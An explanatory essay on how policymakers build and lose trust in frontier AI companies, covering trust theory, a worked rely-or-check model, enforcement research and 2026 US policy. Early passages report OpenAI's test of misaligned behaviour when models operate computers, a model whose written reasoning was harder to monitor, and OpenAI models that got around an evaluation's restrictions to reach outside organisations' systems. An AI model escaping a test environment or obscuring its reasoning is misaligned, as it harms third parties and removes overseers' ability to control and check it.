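# Policymakers' Trust in AI Companies: How It Is Built, Tested and Lost

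## What does it mean for a policymaker to trust an AI company?

A policymaker trusts an AI company when they are willing to depend on how it behaves without checking or controlling all of it. Policymakers here are the legislators, ministers, executive officials, regulators and attorneys general who make or enforce public rules. The companies are mostly frontier developers, the few firms (including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Governments know much less about these models than the firms do, so much of AI policy relies on what the firms tell them.

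Suppose an official has to decide whether GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026, is safe enough to leave alone. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports the results of OpenAI's internal test of how its models behave when operating a computer. The share of misaligned outcomes, where a model acts against its developers' intentions, fell from 18.8% with an earlier model to 3.4% with Astra. OpenAI also disclosed that Astra's written reasoning, which developers read to see what a model is doing, was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. OpenAI designed the test, ran it and decided what to publish. The official can read the figures but has no easy way to tell whether 3.4% is low enough, or what a different test would have found.

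### The information gap

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, found "systemic opacity" in the industry. It listed safety practices and testing before release among the areas where outsiders know too little. It also noted that AI evaluation is not yet a rigorous science, so even a company that opened all its files would give policymakers evidence that is hard to interpret.

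The gap is probably widest for models that no outsider has used. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* cites accounts that some unreleased models at the leading companies are far more capable than the public ones. It also reports that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI have asked whether their companies can release the most advanced models safely. An official who reads this has no independent way to confirm it.

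*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock in bad rules by acting too early or may leave people exposed to serious harm by waiting too long. AI companies have much of the expertise that would help governments with this dilemma, and they keep hiring more of it. One of the report's co-authors has since moved to Anthropic, and one of its advisers to OpenAI.

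### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Much of what reaches officials is assurance, meaning a company's statements to government that it is acting, or will act, safely or responsibly. An official can believe an assurance, doubt it, or act on it while doubting it, and people who talk about "trusting the labs" tend not to distinguish between these responses.

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that it will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control it. A company is trustworthy if it has the qualities that would justify that willingness, namely competence, honesty and regard for the public's interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry describes trust as an attitude, here the policymaker's, and trustworthiness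 as a property, here the company's. A policymaker can therefore trust a company that is not trustworthy, or distrust one that is.

A policymaker relies on a company when they act on its assurance, for example by not writing a rule. They can do this without trusting the company, and even while seriously doubting it. In the philosopher Richard Holton's account, relying on something only requires planning on it happening. Annette Baier, another philosopher, proposed telling reliance from trust by how people react when you fail them. They feel betrayed if they trusted you, but only disappointed if they merely relied on you.

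People often cooperate without trust, Mayer and colleagues pointed out, because outside controls protect them or because they have no alternative. The US government did so in 2026. In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons. President Trump and the defense secretary then outlined a six-month phase-out of Anthropic's tools across government. In May the Commerce Department's testing unit, CAISI, announced a renegotiated agreement to evaluate Anthropic's models, as Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* recounts. By allowing itself six months to stop using the products of a company it called a risk, the government was relying on a supplier it distrusted, presumably because it could not replace those products sooner.

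An official can also trust a company without relying on it. They may think highly of the company's safety staff and still want a binding rule, because the rule would also apply to competitors and to whoever runs the company in five years.

Light regulation is weak evidence of trust. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that when Trump postponed an earlier draft of the order in May 2026, he said he did not want a regulatory "blocker" in the way of the American lead over China. That reason does not depend on whether the companies deserve confidence.

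### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Mayer and colleagues reviewed earlier research on why people trust each other and reduced the many factors to three: the other party's perceived ability, benevolence and integrity. Trust also depends on the trusting party's own general readiness to trust.

Ability means competence in a particular domain, and it does not carry over to others. A company can be superb at training models but mediocre at containing them. Tom's Hardware reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models got around the restrictions on an internal evaluation and reached systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and to the Australian and Canadian governments. The escape gives an official direct evidence about whether OpenAI can keep a model inside a test, but on its own it gives little evidence about OpenAI's honesty.

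Benevolence is the extent to which the other party seems to want to do you good, apart from any profit motive. This is an awkward standard for a business. OpenAI reportedly backs tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips, while cheaper Chinese models are eroding the big American labs' advantage. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute told Tom's Hardware that he thinks many of the industry's safety views are sincere, but that the companies are commercially vulnerable. An official has to ask whether the limits would protect the public, OpenAI's market, or both.

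Integrity means holding to principles that the trusting party finds acceptable, so two officials can reach opposite conclusions about a company's integrity from the same conduct. When Anthropic kept its limits on autonomous weapons under pressure from the Pentagon, a very large customer, some officials could have concluded that the company's conduct matched its words. The Pentagon rejected the principle itself, so on this definition it had no reason to credit Anthropic with integrity for keeping to it.

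Strength in one quality does not reliably make up for weakness in another, and each is a matter of degree. Mayer and colleagues also expected integrity to matter most early in a relationship, because people can learn about it from the other party's record and from third parties, whereas they can learn about benevolence only by dealing with that party over time. A newly appointed regulator is at roughly that early stage with an AI company.

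The model is limited here because it describes one individual trusting another, while a company is a changing group of people, some of whom will have left by the time a promise falls due. The original model also assumes that the person who trusts has something of their own to lose. A regulator who misjudges a developer mostly puts other people at risk, and so has reason to ask for more evidence than they would in private life.

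Of the three, benevolence is the hardest to apply to a policymaker's trust in a company. The political scientist Russell Hardin proposed an alternative based on self-interest, in which someone is trustworthy when it is in their own interest to keep the relationship going and therefore to take your interests into account. A developer that deals honestly with a regulator because it will need that regulator next year would qualify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the objection that this is only reliability, which falls short of trustworthiness. Reliability may be enough for many regulatory purposes, as long as the company's interest in the relationship lasts.

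### Well-placed trust

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) applied this literature to AI developers, using the three factors alongside a definition adapted from the social scientist Diego Gambetta. In their paraphrase, we trust someone when we think they are likely enough to act in ways that benefit us, or at least do not harm us, that we would consider cooperating with them. Mayer and colleagues had objected that Gambetta's wording confuses trust with cooperation, which can happen when nothing is at stake. The definition is still useful to an official because it treats trust as a judgment that a probability is high enough, and evidence can correct that judgment. Brundage and colleagues concluded that confidence in a developer should be proportional to the evidence available, and that developers should therefore make claims outsiders can check. Otherwise,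 they warned, people may swing between blind trust and blind rejection.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill reached a similar position from another direction. "More trust is not an intelligent aim in this life," she said in her talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, responding to politicians and executives, who often talk of rebuilding trust as though more were always better. *What makes a Good Auditor?* sets out her argument at more length. Nobody can manufacture trust directly, because it is the other party's to give or withhold. Trust has value for the giver only when the recipient deserves it, so the sensible aim is to trust those who deserve it and refuse those who don't. Bernard Madoff's investors trusted too much, and parents who refused the MMR vaccine for their children trusted too little.

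Judging who is trustworthy is hard because untrustworthy people have to hide what they are. O'Neill argues that when an institution is opaque and its expertise is hard to understand, outsiders need indirect evidence of its honesty, competence, reliability and motives. She adds that people seldom need to judge a whole profession or industry, and usually need to know whether a particular claim or commitment is sound. A regulator would therefore do better to ask whether a company will run the tests it has promised before releasing a particular model than to ask whether the AI industry can be trusted.

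She also cautions that more paperwork may not build trust. Over two or three decades, institutions added audits, targets and reporting duties, while polls generally showed trust falling. She thinks this is partly because these systems often produced information that outsiders could not use. A developer could publish hundreds of pages on its testing and leave an official no better able to judge the company.

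Public trust is a separate matter. O'Neill notes that polls measure attitudes toward whole categories of people or institutions, and that these attitudes need not match the evidence, so a company's poor standing in a survey does not show that it is untrustworthy. Most citizens also do not judge developers' claims for themselves. Brundage and colleagues compare them to airline passengers, who trust a manufacturer because of the laws, norms and institutions behind air safety and pay little attention to its publicity. Policymakers are part of the institutions that citizens rely on in this way. They can demand documents, question executives and write rules, which a citizen cannot do, and if they trust the wrong company, the trust of the people who depend on them is misplaced too.

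### The documents and the testers

For AI companies, much of O'Neill's indirect evidence comes from two kinds of document and a few outside bodies.

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A system card, or model card, is the company's own report on how it tested a particular model and what it found.

An external evaluator or auditor is an outside body that tests a company's models or checks whether its safety controls work. AI labs have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

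The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models by agreement with the companies. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, inside NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The center is small, with an allocation of $10 million a year according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), which reported in November that it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. By then it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

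UK AISI, the AI Security Institute, is the British government body that tests frontier models. Its annual budget is about eight times CAISI's, according to the Associated Press.

### What trust changes in policy

Trust most visibly affects whether rules are voluntary or binding. Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers may give the government access to models with advanced hacking abilities for up to 30 days before other selected partners get them. The order rules out using the framework to create any mandatory licence. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* reports that OpenAI called the same day for binding national rules and compulsory testing by CAISI, arguing that democratic governments, not individual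 companies, should make safety decisions. The Decoder also observed that compulsory reviews would favour large, well-funded firms, which again raises the question of benevolence. California took a middle course with SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier AI. As Ziosi describes it, the state trusts companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them, but it also empowers public bodies to verify their claims, which strictly speaking reduces how much it is trusting them.

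Trust also affects how fast a model reaches the market. Earlier drafts of the June order reportedly gave the government 90 days of early access (Mondaq, *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*). Later that month, the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and let the government approve access customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*). The reason was security. Officials may not have thought OpenAI dishonest, but they were unwilling to leave the choice of customers to the company.

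Sharing information requires companies to trust the government as well. NIST says developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can see what the models are capable of. A leak of such a model could do real damage, and a company that expected one would have good reason to share less. Confidentiality makes companies willing to share, but it also keeps information from other people. Tucker (2026) reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that many details of the June order's testing process remain confidential. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objected that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes.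 A legislator without access to the results has to trust the agency as well as the company.

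## When is it reasonable to rely on a company's word?

Officials cannot verify everything an AI company tells them, so they have to choose which claims to check and which to accept on the company's word. The right choice depends on how likely the company is to behave badly, how much damage that would do, and how much a check would cost.

### Relying or checking

Suppose a developer promises to run certain safety tests before it releases a model. An official can accept the promise or pay to verify it. Relying is the cheaper choice when

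P(irresponsible) × P(harm if irresponsible) × loss < cost of checking

The left side is the expected loss from relying on the company's word. Here, an irresponsible company is one that cuts corners when it can. The formula assumes that a responsible company causes no harm and that a check prevents all harm.

In this invented example, the official thinks there is a 0.7 probability that the company is responsible. An irresponsible company causes harm half the time. The harm costs 100, and checking costs 10. The expected cost of relying on the company's word is 0.3 × 0.5 × 100 = 15, so the official should check. Relying has the lower expected cost once the probability of irresponsibility falls below 0.2.

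Real checks miss some problems. If this one prevented only half the harm, it would save 7.5, less than its cost of 10. The official would then rely on the company without thinking any better of it. Officials may be relying on frontier AI companies for a similar reason, since model evaluation is not yet a rigorous science, and the remedy is better tests.

The formula also doesn't show that the agency pays for checking a company's claims from its own budget, while the public bears most of the loss if the agency relies on a false claim. An agency short of money will therefore be tempted to rely on companies more than it should.

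### What a kept promise shows

The official can revise the 0.7 as evidence comes in, using Bayes' rule. The rule is simplest in odds:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if responsible) ÷ P(evidence if irresponsible)

A probability of 0.7 means odds of 7 to 3, or about 2.33. Suppose a responsible company keeps a checkable promise 95% of the time and an irresponsible one 60% of the time. Each kept promise then multiplies the odds that the company is responsible by 0.95 ÷ 0.60, or about 1.58. A broken promise multiplies them by 0.05 ÷ 0.40, or 1/8.

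| Record so far | Probability of responsibility | Expected loss from relying | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 15.0 | Check |
| One promise kept | 0.79 | 10.7 | Check |
| Two kept | 0.85 | 7.3 | Rely |
| Two kept, then a lapse | 0.42 | 28.9 | Check |
| Two kept, a lapse, then four kept | 0.82 | 8.9 | Rely |

A lapse counts for so much because even irresponsible companies keep most of their promises, whereas responsible ones rarely break any. After the lapse, the company has to keep four more promises before relying is again the cheaper choice, and a fifth to regain all the standing it had. (Real officials may forgive faster or slower than this, which is a question for experiments on trust repair.)

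The decision to rely on a company's word also depends on the official's starting estimate, so two officials could reason correctly from the same record and reach different conclusions. An official who began at 0.5 would need to see four kept promises before relying on the company's word, while one who began at 0.9 could rely on it from the outset.

If responsible and irresponsible companies are equally likely to announce that they take safety seriously, the announcement multiplies the odds that a company is responsible by one, so a probability of 0.7 stays at 0.7. Until the company has had a chance to keep or break its promise, only a costly signal, meaning one that a careless company would find too expensive to imitate, can change the estimate.

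A promise can also be so easy to keep that keeping it shows almost nothing. In *Regulating Aged Care*, a study of nursing-home inspection in the United States, England and Australia, Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite (2007) describe an American home that had to write goals into its residents' care plans. It chose goals such as having a resident smoke in their room only three days a week. The same home had rodent droppings and staff who had never learned CPR. An AI company could make a similarly easy promise by committing to publish a safety framework without saying what would be in it. If responsible companies kept such promises 99% of the time and irresponsible ones 95%, the official would need to see 14 kept promises, instead of two, before relying on a company's word.

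The official also has to find out whether the company kept its promise. If the only evidence is the company's own report, and a careless company would report the same thing, the report gives the official no more reason to trust the company. Early checks also build the record that might justify relying on the company later, so they are worth more than the formula implies.

### The enforcement dilemma

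This calculation holds the company's behaviour fixed, but companies respond to how regulators treat them. *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (Scholz, 1984) models the relationship as a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

Scholz's example drew on two pollution cases in California. In one district, a manufacturer and the local agency agreed on a change to production that cut emissions by more than the legally required equipment would have, and for less money. In another, a firm fought a similar rule in court and eventually installed the smallest device the law allowed. Scholz put rough figures on these two outcomes and then imagined the other two, in which only one side cooperates.

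| | Agency is flexible | Agency enforces strictly |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | 100 tons less pollution; firm pays $2 million | 125 tons less; firm pays $4 million |
| Firm evades | 50 tons less; firm pays $1 million | 75 tons less; firm pays $3 million |

In a single encounter, the firm saves $1 million by evading and the agency gets another 25 tons by enforcing strictly, whatever the other does. So they end up with 75 tons and a $3 million bill, although both would prefer 100 tons and $2 million.

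Repeated dealings can change this. Suppose the agency plays tit for tat, staying flexible until the firm evades and then enforcing strictly until the firm complies again. A firm that decides to evade from now on saves $1 million once and pays an extra $1 million in every later round. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the weight the firm gives to the future, which Scholz calls w. This weight combines the discount on later money with the firm's estimate of the chance of another round. With these payoffs, the firm does better by cooperating as long as w is above 0.5. Scholz put the average industrial firm's cost of capital at up to 20%, which gives a w of about 0.8.

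The result gives some support to Russell Hardin's idea that trustworthiness can rest on a company's interest in keeping a relationship going, but it also shows when that interest is too weak to prevent evasion. If the firm sees only a 60% chance of another round, w drops to 0.48 and evasion becomes its better option. An AI developer close to bankruptcy, or one that expected its next model to put it beyond any regulator's reach, would have little reason to protect the relationship.

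Secrecy has a similar effect. The longer an agency takes to discover what a firm has done, the more tempted the firm is to cheat. Scholz represents this by making each round longer. On his figures, if a violation took four years to surface, w would fall to about 0.41. A broken promise about how a developer uses an unreleased model internally could stay hidden for a long time.

Companies have reason to be cautious too, because a developer that volunteers bad news is relying on the government's word. Scholz notes that agencies under public pressure after a disaster tend to crack down on every firm, including those that have cooperated.

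### Starting with persuasion

Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, reached Scholz's conclusion from a different account of what motivates companies. Scholz assumed that firms only want to minimise costs. Braithwaite's interviews and observation in coal mining, pharmaceuticals and nursing homes had convinced him that managers often also want to obey the law and do their jobs well, and that these motives compete with the desire to cut costs in the same person. When managers are chasing money, they will exploit a regulator that relies only on persuasion. But a regulator that mostly punishes will insult them when they are trying to be responsible, and may lead a whole industry to resist.

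Their answer was to start with persuasion and escalate only when it fails. They drew this as a pyramid, with most of the activity at the bottom. In their example, a regulator that cannot persuade a firm sends a warning letter, then imposes civil fines, then prosecutes, then suspends the firm's licence or shuts the plant, and finally revokes the licence. If the firm starts to comply, the regulator should forgive it.

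The middle levels of the pyramid matter because a regulator whose only penalty is drastic can hardly ever use it. Ayres and Braithwaite cite the example of taking a television station off the air, which is politically impossible for all but the most extraordinary offences, so companies do not take the threat seriously. The US government has a similar problem with AI companies whose products it needs. The voluntary testing framework in Trump's June 2026 order belongs at the bottom of the pyramid, and it creates no licence that the government could suspend or revoke.

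Regulators who can impose tougher penalties may not use them, and the penalties may not work if they do. According to Braithwaite and colleagues, the inspectors at the American home with the smoking goals thought it should probably close, but a company lawyer had recently given them a hard time in another case and they could not face a repeat. In Australia, inspectors found that 45 of the 72 nursing homes run by Bupa failed health and safety standards, and 13 homes lost funding and the right to admit new residents. An article in Pearls and Irritations, an Australian policy journal, argued that none of this seemed to have prompted Bupa's management to act.

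The pyramid also works poorly when a regulator and a company deal with each other only once. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that a purely profit-seeking firm will cheat every time in that case.

### Does being trusted improve behaviour?

The best-known evidence that trust can improve compliance comes from Australian nursing homes. In *Trust and Compliance*, Braithwaite and Makkai (1994) examined whether managers take advantage of inspectors' trust or respond to it by complying better.

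Their data came from a larger project, whose design Makkai and Braithwaite (1996) describe in detail in *Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance*. Starting in 1987, government teams inspected 410 homes around the country's four largest metropolitan centres. Each team had at least two inspectors, including a trained nurse, and spent an average of six and a half hours in a home. The team rated the home on 31 standards in areas such as health care, privacy and safety, and the researchers added up the ratings to give a compliance score from 0 to 31. They also interviewed the directors of nursing, who ran the homes. Inspectors returned to 341 of the homes, mostly 18 to 20 months later, so the researchers could see how compliance had changed.

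Nursing homes later complied better if their managers believed that inspectors had treated them as trustworthy. Braithwaite and Makkai concluded that regulators should start with dialogue and trust, and escalate to punishment if a company abuses that trust.

The study is informative but not conclusive, because homes were not randomly assigned to trusting or distrustful inspectors. Inspectors were also more distrustful toward homes that were untrustworthy and at risk of slipping into poor care, so some managers may have felt trusted because their homes were already improving. Controlling for the first score reduces this problem but does not remove it.

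Results from the nursing homes suggest that a pleasant manner is not enough to improve compliance. Makkai and Braithwaite found only mixed support for the idea that fair treatment improves it. Of the aspects of fairness they measured, only managers' sense of some control over the process was significantly associated with improvement. *Reintegrative Shaming and Compliance with Regulatory Standards* (1994) reported that compliance fell in homes whose inspectors stigmatised offenders, while homes with tolerant and understanding inspectors had middling results. Results were best where inspectors made their disapproval clear but did not treat the manager as an outcast, though even this had no effect where the home and the inspectors had no continuing connection.

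It is hard to know how far these findings apply to AI, because nursing homes are small organisations with established standards of care, and an inspector can walk around and talk to the residents. The inspectors in these studies showed trust while they inspected, so the result supports treating a developer's staff as honest during an audit, but not skipping the audit.

### Where a good record misleads

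The Bayesian calculation assumes that a company is always either responsible or irresponsible, but companies change owners, executives and financial circumstances. Suppose a responsible company in the worked example has a 10% chance of turning irresponsible before its next promise falls due. After two kept promises, the probability that the company is responsible drops from 0.85 to 0.77 and the expected loss rises from 7.3 to 11.6, so the official should go back to checking. A company's behaviour can even change from month to month. Ayres and Braithwaite quote the view that the regulator should expect the worst from "Fred" but can work things out when "Harry" is on duty.

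They also describe managers who act responsibly only until enough money is at stake. Policymakers cannot tell where that point is from a record of promises that were easy to keep. A developer may for years publish every document it has promised without ever facing a harder choice, such as whether to hold back a finished model while a competitor releases one. Past good behaviour can even make cheating easier. Scholz reports that many inspectors at OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, recalled being duped at least once by a firm they had inspected casually because it had cooperated before.

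A good record is even less useful when the possible loss is very large. If the loss from harm in the example were 10,000 instead of 100, the expected loss after two kept promises would be 730, against a checking cost of 10. To rely on the company, the official would need to be 99.8% sure that it was responsible, which would take 12 kept promises in a row. If there were also a 1% chance that a responsible company turned irresponsible between promises, the probability of irresponsibility could never fall below 1%. The expected loss would then never fall below 50, which is still more than the cost of checking, so no record would be long enough to justify relying on the company. For dangers on that scale, officials should be willing to spend far more on checking, or look for ways to limit the damage if the company fails.

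### Should regulators trust companies at all?

Some people think regulators should start from distrust. The ECPR, a European association of political scientists, summarised the argument in a call for research: citizens need to trust regulators, so regulators should distrust the companies, and if companies could be trusted, inspections would be unnecessary. Trust can also distort an official's judgment. Makkai and Braithwaite (1992), in *In and Out of the Revolving Door*, found three distinct forms of capture among Australian nursing-home inspectors: identifying with the industry, sympathising with firms' difficulties in meeting the standards, and a lack of toughness. In the worked example, a captured official starts with too high a prior and explains away the lapses. In *Responsive regulation*, a later summary of his approach, Braithwaite argues that money will corrupt regulation unless third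 parties take part in it.

The usual reason given for relying on a company's word is that nobody can check everything. Scholz cites figures from the early 1980s showing that OSHA had 1,515 sites for every inspector, compared with 63 for California's milk and dairy inspectors. AI has only a few frontier developers, but there is a lot to check inside each one, including training runs, security, internal uses of unreleased models and the tests themselves. CAISI has only a small budget for all of this.

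Blanket distrust can also leave regulators with less information, because a company that expects punishment for every problem it reports will probably report fewer. According to the ECPR's summary, Gunningham and Sinclair (2009) found that when regulators began to act from distrust, both relations and compliance got worse. *Why openness with health inspectors pays* (1994), which used the same 410 nursing homes, found that good homes were typically open with inspectors while poor ones typically were not, and that the information inspectors received helped them improve care.

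*Trust in regulatory relations* argues that trust and checking can reinforce each other, and criticises responsive regulation for treating them as substitutes. Officials can combine the two by checking a few promises, chosen unpredictably, and relying on the company's word for the rest. If they verify one promise in five and always detect a breach when they look, a company can expect to lose by cheating as long as the penalty is more than five times what it would gain. Penalties can also deter other companies. In a study of pollution rules at industrial plants, Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that a fine on one plant improved compliance at others under the same regulator almost as much as at the fined plant.

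Spot checks are less effective when a company can gain a lot by breaking its word. Suppose skipping a safeguard let a developer release a model months early and earn an extra $1 billion. If officials checked one time in five, the penalty would have to exceed $5 billion to deter the developer. With a smaller penalty, officials would have to check much more often.

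## How far do policymakers rely on AI companies today?

Nobody seems to have published a survey of policymakers' trust in AI companies. Researchers and pollsters have asked policymakers related questions, such as whether they want AI regulated and whose advice they value. Policymakers' decisions are better evidence of how far they rely on the companies. The US federal government has mostly asked companies to act voluntarily, while the European Union and California have passed binding rules.

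### What surveys of policymakers measure

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports surveys of 524 local officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74% between the two, as ChatGPT became widely known. When asked about specific policies, 72% backed regulation to ensure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair. These figures don't measure distrust, since officials can want binding rules even for companies they trust. Many of the officials also felt poorly informed about AI, which may lead them to depend on the companies' expertise whether or not they trust the companies.

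An older survey comes closer to measuring trust. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff report emailing 7,355 US state legislators in December 2021 and receiving answers from 129 offices in 44 states. Among Democrats, 67% preferred formal government regulation of AI and the rest looser government oversight. Among Republicans, 38% preferred formal regulation, 53% looser oversight and 8% self-regulation by industry. Republicans made up about two-thirds of the sample, so that 8% is about seven people.

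The legislators also ranked seven groups by how important it was to listen to them on AI. Republicans ranked private companies one standard deviation higher than Democrats did. The ranking doesn't show why: legislators may listen to companies because they believe them, or because the companies will have to carry out whatever the legislature decides. The survey is also a weak guide to what legislators think now, because its response rate was 2% and it was conducted before ChatGPT was released.

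Legislators' votes did not always match these preferences. Jacobson and colleagues describe a 2019 Idaho law on software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Although Republicans were less inclined to regulate, the state's Republican-dominated legislature voted unanimously to open the documents behind such software to public inspection, with no exception for trade secrets. In Colorado in 2021, Democrats passed a law on insurers' use of AI over Republican opposition. It required insurers to test their own systems and report the results, but it had no enforcement. Neither law concerned frontier developers, but both suggest that a politician's stated view of regulation is a poor guide to how much they will leave to companies.

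British surveys have a similar gap. For Teneo's *Persuasion with Precision* (2026), the polling firm Yonder asked 102 MPs in early 2026 which arguments about AI would most persuade MPs. The strongest arguments against using more AI were fraud and abuse (31%) and unpredictable harms (29%). Only about 10% chose, from six reassurances, the fact that the government's own institute tests advanced models before deployment. However, the MPs were guessing what would sway their colleagues, and Teneo, a corporate communications consultancy, wanted to know what persuades politicians rather than whom they trust. UKTN's *Just 6% of MPs trust regulators to govern AI, survey finds* (2023) reported an earlier YouGov poll of 108 MPs in which 6% thought existing regulators had the skills to handle AI, but MPs who doubt the regulators may doubt the companies even more.

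Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* reports on an anonymous poll of 40 state legislators in March 2026. It found that 73% of the Democrats wanted federal regulation, while 40% of the Republicans preferred state regulation and 28% preferred federal. Only 8% of the Republicans, probably two people, wanted no regulation. The largest sample comes from Penta Group, which surveyed 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff. According to Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers*, 27% said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025, and six in ten used it every day. These officials evidently find the products useful, but someone can use a chatbot to draft a memo without believing what its maker says about safety.

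Polls mostly find that the public does not trust AI companies. Common Dreams reported that in a poll of likely US voters by the advocacy group Demand Progress, 8% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans trusted AI companies to give safety enough priority.

Researchers could easily ask legislators the same thing, and two questions from *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) would suit them. One asked whether people trusted the creators of large language models to put safety over profits, and the other asked whether they trusted an AI's creators to control all its current and future versions. The first is roughly about benevolence and the second about ability, so the answers would show which quality officials doubt.

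### The June 2026 executive order

The main US arrangement for seeing models before release is the voluntary framework in Trump's order of 2 June 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the order is similar to the draft he pulled on 21 May.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the framework covers, using classified tests of how well they can hack. If a developer grants the 30 days of early access, officials are meant to use that time to find and fix security weaknesses the model could exploit, and they have to protect the company's secrets. The model then goes to a limited group of "trusted partners", whom the company and the government choose together.

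A developer can decline all of this. The order does not require safety testing or give the government power to stop a launch. However, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues advise in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that developers who decline may find it harder to win government contracts or get early access to federal cybersecurity resources. A developer that sells little to the government would have less to lose by refusing.

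President Biden's order of October 2023, which Trump rescinded at the start of his term, required developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power to notify the government before training and to share the results of their safety tests. It did not encourage them to hand over the models. Officials therefore had a right to the test results but had to rely on companies to report them accurately. Under Trump's order, officials can examine a model for themselves, but only if the company lets them. Crowell & Moring call Trump's order the most far-reaching federal venture into the AI market so far, even though it is voluntary.

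The order also covers only the danger of hacking. A model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would not meet the threshold, so officials would depend on CAISI's separate testing agreements with the companies, which are also voluntary.

### The White House Accord

The administration increased its reliance on AI companies on 29 September 2026, when Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The executives came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, which makes most of the chips the others use.

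According to Infosecurity Magazine, the two-page document sets out four layers of control. Each company should have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including the risks of cyber, biological and chemical attacks. They should also keep models from getting into computer systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator should also assess the controls. An independent committee of the company's board should receive reports from all these people and make sure that the company acts on them.

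The accord sets no penalty for a company that skips a layer and no rule on who picks the auditors, so each company will presumably choose its own. The reports go to the company's board, and as Infosecurity Magazine describes the four layers, none involves sending the reports to the government. An official who relies on the accord must therefore trust the company to design the controls, hire a competent auditor and disclose any problems the auditor finds.

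Trump called the accord "morally binding". He said it would work because the executives' companies would be at stake if something went wrong, and because they would be policing each other (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

The first part has some merit, because a serious accident could ruin a developer. But a company can lose no more than its own value, while the public could lose much more, so a risk that makes sense for the company may still be bad for everyone else. The second part requires rivals to know what happens inside each other's labs. They agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which may help, but a competitor has no more right than a regulator to inspect an unreleased model.

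The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reported that experts disagreed about the accord. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought it was meant to balance regulation with room for innovation, including innovation in safety. His colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of putting so much faith in self-policing after that year's hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

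Policymakers can check whether a company has the board committee for AI safety that its executives publicly promised in the accord. However, the Associated Press noted that the companies had already taken or promised some of the accord's steps, so taking those steps would be weak evidence of responsibility.

Officials have left themselves room to rely on the companies less. The text says it may make sense over time to turn the steps into laws and regulations, and Trump said a committee of about ten people would oversee the enterprise. House Speaker Mike Johnson described the document as a statement of standards that sets expectations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that day that the mechanism for addressing the risks was still under discussion.

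### Europe, California and Britain

European and Californian legislators have made some of the accord's requests legally binding. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI, with significant penalties for breaking them, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how they manage serious risks. Companies still run most of the tests and write most of the documents under these laws, so officials still depend on their honesty. However, a false or missing document can now put a company in breach of the law.

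Britain has stayed closer to the American approach. The Labour government came to office in 2024 promising binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models, but it has put off the bill. UK AISI tests models before release only if their developers agree. Levi and colleagues still think this gives government a more institutionalised role than the American framework does.

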